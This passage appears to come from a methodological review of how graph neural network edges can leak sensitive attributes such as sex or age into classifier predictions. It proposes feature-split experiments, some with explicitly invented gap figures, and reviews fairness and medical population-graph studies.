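The ΔSP values in this table are invented. In the example, a lender puts income and years in the job in G, and loan amount, savings and loan purpose in C.

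| Arm | Classifier features | Edges | ΔSP (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No edges | C | self-links only | 2 |
| 2. Split graph | C | drawn from G | 7 |
| 3. Rewired graph | C | those of arm 2, randomly rewired with everyone's number of neighbours unchanged | 2.5 |
| 4. Open columns | C and G | self-links only | 8 |
| 5. Cleaned graph | C | drawn from G after removing the part predictable from sex | 3 |
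| 6. Full overlap | C and G | drawn from C and G | 9 |

Each comparison with the split graph answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Split graph − no edges | 5 | the total effect of the graph |
| Split graph − rewired graph | 4.5 | the effect of who is linked to whom |
| Split graph − open columns | −1 | whether the edges transmit more than the same columns shown openly |
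| Split graph − cleaned graph | 4 | the part of the effect tied to sex |
| Full overlap − split graph | 2 | how much of the gap disappears with the split |

In this example, the graph adds 5 points to the gap, nearly all of which come from linking people with similar incomes and job histories. Most of that increase disappears if the lender removes sex differences from those columns before drawing the edges. Withholding income and job tenure from the classifier does little if the lender still uses them to draw the edges, because the gap is 7 points, compared with 8 if the classifier could see those columns. Splitting the features reduces the gap from 9 points under full overlap to 7.

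The graph adds 5 points for a classifier that lacks income and job tenure, but the difference between open columns and full overlap is only 1 point. Studies that compare an MLP with a GNN on all the columns make only the second comparison, which on its own would suggest here that the graph has little effect.

Neither figure is wrong, because the effect of the edges depends on what the classifier already has. If the lender adds the edges first and the columns second, the edges contribute 5 points and the columns 2. In the other order, the columns contribute 6 and the edges 1. (This is slightly loose, because C also helps to determine the edges under full overlap.)

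Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar ambiguity in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*. A GNN may forecast electricity demand better than separate models for each place because it shares its weights across places or because it reads the neighbours' data. They add these two components in both orders and report both results. Averaging the lender's results over both orders would give Shapley values of 3 points for the edges and 4 for the columns. But a lender that has already withheld the columns needs to know that the edges add 5 points without them.

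### Measuring the differences

ΔSP is an absolute value, which can distort these subtractions. Suppose the lender's approval rate for women is 2 points above the rate for men without edges and 7 points below it with edges. ΔSP rises by 5 points, from 2 to 7, but the graph has changed the difference by 9 points. It is safer to subtract the signed differences, such as the women's approval rate minus the men's, and take absolute values only when describing a single arm.

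Absolute values also exaggerate small gaps. In a test set of 250 German clients, chance alone gives the measured difference between the groups a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. If there is no real difference, ΔSP will average about 5 points, while the signed differences will average close to zero.

All six arms should use the same test people, because much of the chance variation then cancels out. Suppose two arms disagree about 10% of the people. With 77 women and 173 men in the test set, the standard deviation of the change in the gap is at most about

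$$\sqrt{0.1\left(\tfrac{1}{77}+\tfrac{1}{173}\right)} = 4.3 \text{ points},$$

compared with about 9 points if each arm had its own test set. Cross-validation, which puts every client in a test set once, reduces it to about 2.2 points on German. More random seeds can't reduce this part of the uncertainty, which comes from having only 310 women in the table. Even the invented 5-point effect would be only a little more than two standard deviations. On Bail, with more than 9,000 people in each group, the same calculation gives about half a point.

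Every arm should use the same stopping rule, since Qian and colleagues showed on the German dataset that changing the rule alone can move ΔSP by more than five points. A rule that doesn't depend on the gaps, such as lowest validation loss, is preferable because one that selects for small gaps would tend to hide the differences the experiment is meant to measure. The cut-offs should also give every arm the same approval rate.

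### The same network with self-links only

A GNN and an MLP can differ in depth, in number of weights and in how they are trained, and each difference can change the gap, so the arm without edges should not be just any MLP. For this reason, Campagne and colleagues also compare their GNN with the same GNN after removing its edges.

If each person is linked only to themselves, a GCN's $\hat{A}$ is the identity matrix and the GCN becomes an MLP. The experimenter changes only this matrix and keeps the number of layers, their width, the learning rate and everything else the same.

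GraphSAGE needs a further decision, because it has separate weights for a person's own features and for the neighbours' average. In simplified form, a layer computes

$$H = \sigma\left(XW_1 + \hat{A}XW_2\right).$$

With self-links only, the average is the person's own record, and the layer becomes $\sigma(X(W_1+W_2))$. With no links, the second term vanishes, leaving $\sigma(XW_1)$. Campagne and colleagues point out that the two versions can represent the same functions but parameterise them differently. This can affect training. In plain gradient descent, for example, each step moves the sum $W_1+W_2$ twice as far as it would move $W_1$ alone.

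The version with self-links keeps all the weights in use, so it matches the GNN more closely. *GraphPathology enables geometry-aware reconstruction of spatial transcriptomics from sparse molecular measurements* (2026), which predicts gene activity across tissue samples, includes such a control. In it, the GraphSAGE network receives each node's own features twice, the second time in place of the neighbours' average.

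Matching only the two networks' settings gives a less exact comparison. In *Disease Prediction using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2018) gave their MLP the same number of hidden layers, dropout rate, learning rate and regularisation as their GCN. But on the autism data they trained the MLP for 200 epochs and the GCN for 150. A single layer of their GCN also combines information from nodes several steps apart in the graph, using separate weights for each distance, so the two networks differ in more than the presence of edges.

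### Rewiring the edges

Adding edges gives people information from others who are similar to them in G. Rewiring the edges still gives them information from others, but removes that similarity.

The usual method is the double-edge swap, which *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) applies to networks of academics. Each swap exchanges the ends of two randomly chosen edges, provided neither new edge already exists. In the kNN graph of the five loan applicants, Ana–Beth and Carl–Ed could become Ana–Carl and Beth–Ed. Everyone still has as many neighbours as before, so Dora is still the hub, but Ana now has a neighbour who earns far more than she does. This one swap lowers sensitive homophily from 0.67 to 0.33.

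A large graph needs many swaps. *GraphPathology enables geometry-aware reconstruction of spatial transcriptomics from sparse molecular measurements* aims for five accepted swaps per edge and stops after 100 attempts per edge. Because one rewired graph may be unusual, it also repeats the rewiring with five random seeds, then trains the network with three seeds on each result. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a different method that cuts a chosen percentage of the edges in half, shuffles the halves and rejoins them. This can produce duplicate edges or link people to themselves unless the program checks for both.

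Rewiring keeps each person's number of neighbours because a GCN can partly detect sex from that number if it differs between women and men. This effect is therefore present in both the split graph and the rewired one, so the difference between their results excludes it. The effect is instead included in the difference between the rewired graph and no edges, which is 0.5 points in the invented example.

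That second difference also includes the effect of averaging each person's features with those of random people. In a GCN with ten neighbours per person, random edges shrink any group difference in C to about 30% of its original size relative to the noise, and they weaken the signal about repayment as well. The GCN may then have a small gap only because it predicts badly, which would make the original edges look more harmful by comparison. GraphSAGE can learn to ignore useless neighbours, so it suits this comparison better. With either network, one should check that the rewired version is about as accurate as the version without edges before drawing strong conclusions from its gap.

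Partial rewiring gives more information than a single random graph. The faculty study rewires its network in steps of 10%. In a similarity graph where everyone has about the same number of neighbours, rewiring a share *r* of the edges should change sensitive homophily to

$$h_r = (1-r)\,h + r\,c,$$

where *c* is the chance level. With two equal groups and *h* = 0.90, rewiring half the edges gives 0.70. If the gap comes from who is linked to whom, it should shrink as *r* increases. A gap that stays the same until nearly all the edges are random, or that jumps up and down between steps, would suggest another cause or too much noise.

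A stricter kind of rewiring can separate homophily from the other information in the edges. It replaces the edges a–b and c–d with a–c and b–d only if b and c have the same sex and a and d do too. Everyone then keeps the same number of female and male neighbours, but those neighbours no longer resemble them in income.

This would be useful in the savings-account example, where the leak came from neighbours in the same pay band. After the stricter rewiring, homophily would be unchanged, but about half of everyone's neighbours would have an account and the leak would be gone. If the gap survived, the likely cause would be a plain difference between women and men in C, which the edges pass on by connecting people of the same sex.

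### Showing the same columns openly

In the fourth arm, the classifier receives G as ordinary columns and has no graph. This arm shows the effect of withholding those columns and provides a baseline for measuring what the edges transmit.

The gap could be larger with the edges than with the open columns, even though a neighbour average can't reveal more about a person's sex than that person's graph features do. That limit applies to the best possible prediction of sex, but the classifier is trained to predict repayment. Given income and job tenure directly, it might distinguish reliable from unreliable borrowers among women, and so approve more of them. The neighbour average blurs this information and may leave the classifier with little more than a difference between typical women and typical men.

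The number of labels also matters. A classifier with G as columns has to learn from labelled people how those columns relate to repayment, while the graph also draws on unlabelled people's records. With few labels, the edges could therefore pass on a pattern that the classifier would not have learned from the columns. The comparison is worth running once with all the labels and once with about 10% of them, the share that de Oliveira and Berton kept.

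### Removing what the sensitive attribute predicts

For the fifth arm, the experimenter removes from G whatever can be predicted from the sensitive attribute, then draws the edges again. If the attribute has two values, the simplest way is to subtract the group average from each column:

$$\tilde{g}_i = g_i - \bar{g}_{s_i},$$

where $g_i$ is person *i*'s graph features and $\bar{g}_{s_i}$ is the average for that person's group in the training set.

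The average scaled income is −0.5 for the three women among the loan applicants and 0.75 for the two men. For scaled years in the job, the averages are −0.75 and 1.125. Subtracting them gives:

| Applicant | Income, relative to own group | Years in job, relative to own group | Two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 0 | Carl, Beth |
| Beth | 0 | −0.5 | Carl, Ana |
| Carl | −0.75 | −0.375 | Ana, Beth |
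| Dora | 1 | 0.5 | Ed, Beth |
| Ed | 0.75 | 0.375 | Dora, Beth |

Ana earns little for a woman in this table and Carl earns little for a man, so they are now each other's nearest neighbours. The new kNN graph still has six edges, but only two of them join people of the same sex, down from four. The hub is now Beth instead of Dora.

Subtracting averages doesn't remove all information about sex. If men's incomes vary more than women's, people with extreme values will still mostly be men and tend to be linked to one another. Before using the cleaned columns, the experimenter should try to predict sex from them with several methods and confirm that the balanced error rate is close to one half. If it isn't, the 4-point difference in the example understates the part of the effect tied to sex.

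*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses a more elaborate cleaning step. It finds the main directions in which the features differ between sensitive groups and projects the data to remove them. It fits the scaling and projection on the training set and applies both unchanged to the other sets, which is an equally useful precaution here. However, it also trains its classifiers on the projected features. In a feature-split test, C has to stay unchanged, because otherwise a smaller gap could come from either the cleaner classifier features or the cleaner graph.

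The cleaned graph may also be worse at predicting repayment. If incomes differ between women and men and income affects repayment, removing the difference removes some useful information. A fall in the gap therefore shows that the effect was tied to sex, but not that the information was irrelevant to the loan.

### Choosing which columns draw the edges

The results depend on which columns go into G, and there are at least three reasonable ways to choose them.

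The first way to choose a split is at random. A table with twelve usable columns has 924 possible splits into six for G and six for C, so one can draw perhaps 50 of them and look at the spread of results. This prevents the experimenter from picking a split that gives a striking answer. One can also check whether the graph's effect is larger in the splits where G predicts the sensitive attribute well.

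Random splits tend to leave proxies on both sides. For example, the nine weak, independent proxies together predict group membership with 93% accuracy. If four go to G and five to C, G alone predicts it with 84% accuracy and C alone with 87%. The classifier may already have a large gap without edges, so the edges can add only a little. Averaging over random splits may therefore make the graph look less important than it would be to a lender that had removed the proxies from the classifier.

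Sorting the columns by proxy strength avoids this. The experimenter puts the columns that best predict the sensitive attribute into G and the rest into C, which imitates a lender that withholds suspicious columns from the classifier but still uses them to find similar applicants. Because weak proxies add up, the experimenter should consider how well sets of columns predict the attribute together when ranking them. The ranking should also use only the training set, or the split may partly reflect chance patterns among the test people. This split is a stress test, so its results shouldn't be taken as typical. Putting the strong proxies in C instead shows whether the graph adds anything for a classifier that already has them.

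Outside fairness research, *Graph Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Image Classification with Multi-Feature Aggregation* (2026) tests the combinations systematically. Its columns are the outputs of several programs that turn images into numbers. One program's output determines the edges and another's provides the node features, while the baseline uses the same program's output for both. The same approach would work for a table that divides into a few blocks, such as income, credit history and household, using each block in turn as G.

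The third way is to split the features by subject matter, building the edges from the columns that a real system would use for them. This is the best choice for auditing an existing system. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a standard layout for population graphs, in which the nodes hold imaging features and the edges represent non-imaging similarities, such as similar demographics or the same scan site. It warns that edges based on demographic similarity can entrench demographic structure in the predictions.

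In such a graph, G often includes the sensitive attribute itself. The test then measures the direct use of sex or age as well as any leakage through proxies. Dropping one column from G at a time would help to separate the two effects. Parisot and colleagues did this in 2018 to find out which of sex, age, hospital and a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease made their graphs more accurate. They could have recorded ΔSP for each graph with little extra work.

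With any split, an extra run with the sensitive attribute added to G is a useful check, even if the real system excludes that attribute. If the gap doesn't rise in that run, the classifier may not be using information from neighbours, or C may have too little connection with G to carry anything. A small effect in the main experiment would then be little evidence that the graph is safe.

### Studies that contain parts of the design

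In 2018, Parisot and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to the first three arms. They compared an MLP with models that used either a graph based on non-imaging characteristics or a random graph with the same edge density. They also tested kNN graphs built from the node features. They used ten-fold cross-validation and, when comparing different characteristics, ten random seeds. The data came from 871 people in a study of autism and 540 people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease.

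The graph and classifier features are more fully separated in the Alzheimer's data than in the autism data. In the autism data, Parisot and colleagues multiplied each edge's weight by the similarity of the brain scans of the two people it connected, so the classifier features also helped determine the graph.

Bintsi, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Population-Graph Construction Methods and Graph Neural Networks*, tested a wider range of graphs on about 6,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The models predicted age from 68 brain measurements, which were always the node features. The edges came from 20 non-imaging columns, the brain measurements, or both. The study also included an MLP and a random graph, and all the graphs had roughly 40,000 to 50,000 edges. Four kinds of GNN ran on each graph. Random edges hurt the GCN badly but not GraphSAGE, as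 the argument about averaging with strangers would suggest. However, the random graph did not preserve each person's number of neighbours, and no MLP received the non-imaging columns as input.

Liao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Brain-to-Population Graph Learning Framework for Diagnosing Brain Disorders*, used site, age and gender both to help determine the graph's edges and as input columns. One experiment varied which of these characteristics helped determine the edges, and another varied which of them, along with IQ, the network received as columns. The full model gave the best result in both experiments, which suggests that each experiment left the other use in place. If so, the edge experiment shows only what the edges add when the network can already read age and gender directly. There seems to be no version that uses the characteristics in neither way. The edges are also unusual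 because they link people with similar brains who differ in site, age or gender. Liao and colleagues chose this because they argue that linking people with similar demographics amplifies biases already present in the scans.

These medical studies measured accuracy or prediction error but did not compare results between demographic groups. Song and Palanisamy measured gaps between groups using synthetic data. They trained a GNN on all four combinations of biased or debiased features and biased or debiased edges, repeating each ten times. This separates the two sources of bias, but every combination includes edges, so the experiment does not show how the classifier would behave without a graph.

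## What have experiments with separate sources for edges and node features found?

Fairness researchers and medical researchers have both taken edges and node features from separate sources. In fairness research, most of the graphs are synthetic, with edges generated at random based on each person's group and label. These experiments show that edges alone can create a large gap between groups. Medical researchers compute edges from real columns, such as age and sex, that the classifier doesn't receive as features. Their results suggest that information in the withheld columns reaches the predictions, but the studies below measured only accuracy or error, not gaps between groups.

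### Edges drawn by group and label

On German, Bail and Credit, the edges added little useful information, so Qian and colleagues designed two synthetic graphs in which the edges would matter, Syn-1 and Syn-2, each with 5,000 nodes. The generator first draws each person's sensitive attribute and label, then 48 features, half of which are noisy signals of the label and half of the sensitive attribute. It then links each pair of people with a probability that depends only on their groups and labels. In Syn-1, the chance of an edge is 0.8% between two people in group 0 with negative labels, and 0.1% between someone in group 0 with a positive label and someone in group 1 with a negative label.

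In Syn-1, half of each group has a positive label. In Syn-2, the shares are 56% in group 0 and 44% in group 1.

| | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1, MLP | 78.8 | 1.76 | 4.35 |
| Syn-1, GCN | 87.0 | 10.97 | 10.37 |
| Syn-2, MLP | 71.0 | 10.52 | 7.57 |
| Syn-2, GCN | 79.0 | 22.04 | 24.09 |

The edges raise accuracy by 8 points, and they raise ΔSP by 9 points in Syn-1 and 12 in Syn-2. The standard deviations of ΔSP are about 1 point. The GCN approves roughly half of the people in each graph, so near-constant predictions don't distort this comparison as they did the one on Credit. In Syn-2, the MLP's ΔSP is close to the 12-point gap in the labels, while the GCN's is almost twice as large.

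The accuracy for each type of person suggests a mechanism other than leakage of the sensitive attribute. Leakage seems plausible because the edges are segregated, with *h* at 0.68 in Syn-1 and 0.72 in Syn-2 against a chance level of 0.50, but half of the features already reveal the attribute to the MLP. In the table below, the expected number of neighbours and the share of them with the person's own label are calculated from the edge probabilities.

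| | Neighbours | With the same label | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1, group 0, negative | 17 | 71% | 81.9 | 95.4 |
| Syn-1, group 0, positive | 11 | 67% | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| Syn-1, group 1, negative | 11 | 66% | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Syn-1, group 1, positive | 15 | 68% | 76.3 | 92.3 |
| Syn-2, group 0, negative | 16 | 59% | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| Syn-2, group 0, positive | 19 | 69% | 73.2 | 88.5 |
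| Syn-2, group 1, negative | 19 | 62% | 73.6 | 81.8 |
| Syn-2, group 1, positive | 16 | 52% | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In Syn-1, the four types have nearly the same share of same-label neighbours but different numbers of neighbours. The GCN does best on the two types with the most neighbours, whose averages are the least noisy. Its errors mostly favour group 1. It wrongly approves 21% of negative people in group 1 and 5% in group 0, and wrongly rejects 8% of positive people in group 1 and 18% in group 0.

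In Syn-2, the share of same-label neighbours varies more, and the four types rank in the same order by this share as by the GCN's accuracy. Barely half the neighbours of positive members of group 1 have the same label, and the GCN does slightly worse than the MLP on these members.

Much of the gap therefore seems to arise because the edges predict some people's labels better than others'. A similarity graph could have the same effect, for example if the columns used to draw the edges predict repayment better for men than for women. A lender that tested only whether the graph reveals sex would not detect this difference in accuracy.

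A classifier can be accurate without a large gap. FairGNN, which trains the network against an adversary that tries to guess the sensitive attribute, reduced ΔSP to 1.77 on Syn-1 with an accuracy of 85.1%. On Syn-2, it reduced ΔSP to 1.17, but accuracy fell to 74.7%.

### Editing the edges of real tables

Qian and colleagues also edited the German, Bail and Credit graphs without changing the people or their features. They randomly deleted and added edges of chosen types to make the graphs more useful for prediction. The table gives the values for the GCN before and after these edits. The homophily values follow from the published edge counts.

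| | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges within a sensitive group | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Edges between people with the same label | 0.59 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 71.5 → 82.1 | 84.5 → 92.2 | 73.6 → 82.6 |
| ΔSP | 36.7 → 24.5 | 7.4 → 10.0 | 11.5 → 16.9 |
| ΔEO | 28.8 → 6.2 | 4.3 → 4.5 | 9.6 → 24.3 |

On German and Credit, the edits made the edges much more informative about the labels and hardly changed the segregation by sex or age. Yet the equal opportunity gap fell by more than 20 points on German and rose by almost 15 on Credit.

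The difference probably comes from whose edges changed. On German, Qian and colleagues deleted 4,000 edges between men with different labels and added 1,000 edges among the 201 women who are good risks, which gave each woman about ten more neighbours. On Credit, they only deleted edges between customers over 25 with different labels. (The text gives the number as 30,000, but the edge totals differ by 300,000.) This made the older customers' neighbourhoods much more informative and left the younger customers' unchanged, a kind of change that sensitive homophily can't measure.

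No lender could build these edited graphs, because choosing the edges requires the labels of the people whose outcomes the lender wants to predict. On Credit, the GCN's AUC rose from 67.6% to 91.5%, while the MLP, which used the same columns but no edges, reached 71.4%. The results show how a GCN responds to different edges, but not how accurate it could be on a graph computed from a table.

In two other datasets, Qian and colleagues took edges and features from separate real sources. The nodes are Twitter users, the edges show who follows whom, and the features summarise the users' tweets. The task in the first dataset is to tell basketball players from baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute. ΔSP rose from 30.4 for the MLP to 81.1 for the GCN, the largest increase in any of these experiments. But 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other play the same sport, so even a perfect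 classifier would have a ΔSP of about 86. Accuracy also rose from 66.9% to 95.2%, and ΔEO fell from 9.0 to 3.5, so the higher ΔSP mostly reflects better predictions.

In the second dataset, the task is to tell psychologists from computer scientists, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The edges raised ΔSP from 21.4 to 25.2 and ΔEO from 13.1 to 16.0.

### Four combinations of features and edges

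Song and Palanisamy varied the features and the edges independently. Their synthetic table has 2,500 people and two sensitive attributes, A (groups of 700 and 1,800 people) and B (groups of 500 and 2,000). The biased features are six columns, three with very different averages between A's groups and three with very different averages between B's groups. The debiased features are six columns with the same distribution for everyone.

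For the biased edges, the generator divides people into one block of 500 and one of 2,000. Two people have a 0.5% chance of an edge if they are in the same block and a one in ten million chance if they are not. The smaller group of each attribute makes up 60% of the small block, but 20% of the large block for attribute A and 10% for attribute B. The debiased edges link people whose randomly assigned positions are close together.

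Song and Palanisamy call one attribute major and the other minor, but they seem to swap the names between their appendix and their results. Based on the block sizes, *h* should be about 0.67 for A and 0.80 for B, but the results list these values under the opposite names. As published, the names make the edges look segregated by only one attribute. When the groups are matched correctly, *h* is above chance for both attributes (0.67 against 0.60 for A, and 0.80 against 0.68 for B), so the edges are segregated by both, and more strongly by B.

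The last column of the results is the distance correlation between the predictions and both attributes together, in per cent.

| Features | Edges | ΔSP, A | ΔSP, B | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Debiased | 6.0 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Biased | Debiased | 29.2 | 15.4 | 26.8 |
| Debiased | Biased | 11.9 | 35.9 | 17.0 |
| Biased | Biased | 11.6 | 35.8 | 27.5 |

Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from the features, and that edges and averaging play a complementary role. The distance correlation supports this, since biased features raise it by 14 points and biased edges by only 4. But the parity gap for B supports the opposite conclusion, since biased edges raise it by 20 to 25 points and biased features by at most 5.

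The effects of biased edges and biased features are also not additive. When the edges are biased, biasing the features too barely changes either gap. With biased features, replacing debiased edges with biased ones reduces the gap for A from 29 points to 12. An experimenter who tried only one or two of the combinations could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which ones they chose.

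The third row is the closest to a leakage test, because the features contain no group information. Averaging them over neighbours can't add any, since the features don't depend on the blocks that determine the edges. The number of neighbours could still reveal the block, since people in the small block have 2.5 on average and people in the large one have 10. But a classifier that could only tell the blocks apart would have gaps for B and A in a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, and the reported ratio is 3 to 1, so something else must have distinguished the groups. It's hard to say what, because Song and Palanisamy don't explain how they generated the labels.

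### Varying one setting at a time

The dataset collection *FairCAT-generated datasets for benchmarking fairness-aware GNNs* (2026) provides series of synthetic graphs in which only one property varies. One series splits the sensitive groups 50:50, 70:30 or 90:10. Another sets the correlation between the sensitive attribute and a second attribute to 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95. A third varies the number of nodes from about 33,000 to 8.4 million. The collection also includes imitations of German and a Pokec graph. Its description contains no classifier results.

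The first two series cover useful ranges. If the groups are equally large and the second attribute follows a bell curve with the same spread in each, someone could guess the group correctly from that attribute 52%, 72% and 99.9% of the time at the three correlations. At the lowest correlation, almost any group information in the predictions would have to come from elsewhere, such as the edges, while at the highest the edges could add almost nothing. In the series on group sizes, uncorrected homophily would rise from 0.50 to 0.58 and 0.82 even if the edges were random.

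*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three series of synthetic graphs to test a measure of bias that doesn't require the sensitive attribute. The measure detects whether the training signals from misclassified people form two separate clusters. The first series uses Qian and colleagues' generator and makes the labels increasingly unequal between groups, until 86% of one group and 14% of the other are positive. An accurate classifier's ΔSP would grow across this series with or without edges.

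The second series combines increasingly biased features with random edges. The third combines unbiased features with edges that Zhu and colleagues describe as biased. They divide people into communities by the sum of two features and vary the chance of an edge within a community from 5% to 35%, while keeping the chance between communities at 0.01%. Even at 5%, more than 99% of the edges lie within a community, so the series mostly varies the number of neighbours rather than how segregated the graph is. It is also unclear from the description how the communities relate to the sensitive attribute, since the features that define them are supposed to be unrelated to it.

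Zhu and colleagues' measure rose with the bias setting in all three series, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They report these correlations rather than ΔSP for each graph, so their results don't show how quickly the gap grows with the bias in the edges.

### How generated edges differ from computed ones

An experimenter who uses a generator knows exactly what determined the edges and can change one probability while holding everything else fixed. The synthetic results are therefore good evidence about cause and effect in a GCN, but the size of the effects is a poor guide to how large they would be in graphs computed from a table, for three reasons.

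Edges computed from a table can't contain information that the table lacks. The edges of Syn-1 and Syn-2 depend on the true labels, including those of people in the test set, which is probably why they improve accuracy so much more than the edges of the original German, Bail and Credit graphs do.

Generated edges also follow the same probabilities for everyone of the same type. In Syn-1, every positive member of group 1 has the same expected mix of neighbours, so with enough neighbours a classifier could identify anyone's group almost perfectly. In a similarity graph, by contrast, a person's neighbours can't reveal more about their group than the graph features do.

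Finally, the generator draws each edge independently. Two people in Syn-1 with a common neighbour have at most a 0.8% chance of being neighbours, so a second layer would add mostly new people, unlike in a similarity graph. Qian and colleagues used a single layer, so this affects their results less than it would affect a deeper network's.

A generator like the one in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) would come closer to a similarity graph. Each person has a set of hidden variables. The classifier's features are a random selection of 25 of these, with the influence of the sensitive attribute added. The chance of an edge between two people depends on how similar their hidden variables are and whether they have the same sensitive attribute, so the edges can carry information about hidden variables that the classifier doesn't receive. The generator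 would test for leakage through proxies if the sensitive attribute influenced some of the hidden variables instead of affecting the edges directly.

### Edges from age and sex, features from brain scans

Population graphs avoid these problems because their edges come from real columns. In 2017, Parisot and colleagues gave each pair of brain scans *v* and *w* the edge weight

$$W(v,w) = \mathrm{Sim}(v,w)\sum_{j}\rho\big(M_j(v),\,M_j(w)\big),$$

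where $M_j$ is a non-imaging characteristic such as sex or age. For sex, ρ is 1 if the two people have the same sex and 0 otherwise. For age, it is 1 if they are less than two years apart. The sum therefore counts the characteristics on which the two people match.

The Alzheimer's data contain 1,675 scans of 540 people. The node features are the volumes of 138 brain structures, and the edges depend on sex and age. Sim is 10 if the two scans are of the same person and 1 otherwise, so features and edges have separate sources. The weights between a scan of a 70-year-old woman and some others would be:

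| Other scan | Matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 71 | sex, age | 2 |
| Man aged 71 | age | 1 |
| Woman aged 80 | sex | 1 |
| Man aged 80 | none | 0 (no edge) |
| Same woman, a year later | sex, age | 20 |

A match on sex alone creates an edge, so the graph is dense and strongly segregated by sex. If half of the scans are of women and ages are spread evenly from 55 to 90, more than half of all pairs have an edge, and about 91% of the total edge weight joins people of the same sex, even before counting repeated scans of one person. Brain volumes averaged over hundreds of neighbours come close to the typical values for a person's sex, with extra weight on people of similar age. The network can therefore infer a good deal about sex without receiving it as a node feature.

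This need not make the predictions less fair. Parisot and colleagues chose sex and age because both strongly affect brain volumes. Suppose a brain structure typically measures 3.2 millilitres in women and 3.6 in men. A classifier given only the volume might mistake a healthy woman's 3.2 for shrinkage. A network that can compare her volume with her neighbours' average can treat 3.2 as normal for her, so passing on information about sex would reduce false alarms among women. Withholding sex from a lender's classifier has a different purpose, since the lender isn't supposed to judge women and men by different standards.

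The GCN predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease with 77% accuracy, about 10% better than a linear classifier without edges. With a random graph of the same density, it did no better than the linear classifier. The predictions therefore depended on which scans were neighbours, and so on information from outside the node features. But the random graph also lacks the heavily weighted links between repeated scans of the same person, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of sex and age. Parisot and colleagues chose the network's settings using the full database, so its accuracy may be lower on new patients.

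### Six ways to draw the edges

A 2023 study by Bintsi and colleagues compared more ways of drawing edges. It predicted the ages of people between 47 and 81 from brain measurements. An MLP, which uses no edges, was wrong by 3.73 years on average. The table gives the average error in years for a GCN and GraphSAGE, which received the same measurements as node features.

| Edges drawn from | GCN | GraphSAGE |
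|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.19 | 3.72 |
| Non-imaging columns, nearest neighbours | 4.76 | 3.68 |
| Non-imaging columns, number of exact matches | 4.61 | 3.73 |
| Both, by Parisot and colleagues' formula | 4.21 | 3.74 |
| Brain measurements, nearest neighbours | 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Both, nearest neighbours | 3.93 | 3.76 |

The second and third rows are feature splits. Their edges gave the GCN a lower error than random edges did, but its error was still about a year higher than the MLP's. GraphSAGE with edges between nearest neighbours in the non-imaging columns had the lowest error in the table, but it beat the MLP by only 0.05 years, or 18 days, and the random graph by 0.04. Bintsi and colleagues suggest that the network captured information added by the edges, but a difference this small, reported without a measure of spread, could also be due to chance.

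The choice of edges changes the error by up to 1.3 years for the GCN, which has to blend in the neighbours' measurements, and by less than 0.1 years for GraphSAGE, so the two networks would lead to opposite conclusions about the same edges. A researcher who used only a GCN in a fairness experiment could mistake the error added by blending for an effect of the columns used to build the edges.

Age is the prediction target here, but the results are also relevant when age is the sensitive attribute. The brain measurements predict age to within about four years, so they are a strong proxy for it. Deleting the age column from a medical table would therefore do little to keep age out of a graph built from these scans. Bintsi and colleagues' homophily measure, which reflects how close neighbours are in age, supports this. It is 0.83 for the graph built from brain measurements, 0.78 for the one built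 from non-imaging columns with the same method, and 0.75 for random edges.

### Links within and across demographic groups

The most extreme design would link patients only within demographic groups. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will stay longer than a week, and links two patients only if they have the same sex and age group. Sensitive homophily is then 1 for both attributes, whatever other columns the hospital uses to choose neighbours.

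In this graph, averaging over neighbours would make even a small difference between the sexes easy to detect. If the averages of a blood measurement for women and men differ by 0.4 standard deviations, one patient's own value identifies their sex correctly 58% of the time. If the neighbours all share the patient's sex but are otherwise a random sample, the average of 25 neighbours' values identifies it correctly 84% of the time, and the average of 100 does so 98% of the time. Accuracy can keep approaching 100% as neighbours are added, because sex is one of the features used to build the graph.

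Liao and colleagues did the reverse by linking people who had similar brains but differed in gender, age or hospital. Their network averages each kind of neighbour separately, with its own weights, and then combines the results. In the gender part of the graph, every edge joins a woman and a man, so *h* is 0.

Gender can still be recoverable when *h* is 0. When neighbours are random members of the other sex, averaging multiplies the difference between the groups by 2*h* − 1 = −1, which reverses its sign and leaves its size unchanged. Separate weights would let the network learn to recognise a woman by her typically male neighbours. Requiring the brains to be similar should weaken this effect, because it selects the men whose scans look most like hers. One would have to measure how much gender information remains, for example by trying to predict gender from the neighbour averages.

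*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, the June 2026 survey that warned about demographic edges, calls the choice of graph in medicine "the first and most consequential modelling decision". But none of the medical studies above measured gaps between groups, though others may have.

The existing data would allow only a rough first check. Of the 540 people in the Alzheimer's data, 289 developed the disease during the study. If half of those 289 were women and a model detected 77% of the cases in each sex, the difference between the two detection rates would still have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points from chance alone, so an equal opportunity gap would have to be around 10 points or more to be distinguishable from chance.

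## When does a feature-split test mislead?

Correlated columns, an uninformative graph or a convenient choice of split can make the edges look more or less harmful than they are, even on tables much larger than the Alzheimer's data.

### Proxies among the classifier features

G and C can share no columns and still contain much of the same information. If a lender draws the edges from income and gives the classifier each applicant's rent, the classifier can partly infer income, and through it sex, without any edges. A gap that remains after the split may therefore not come from the graph.

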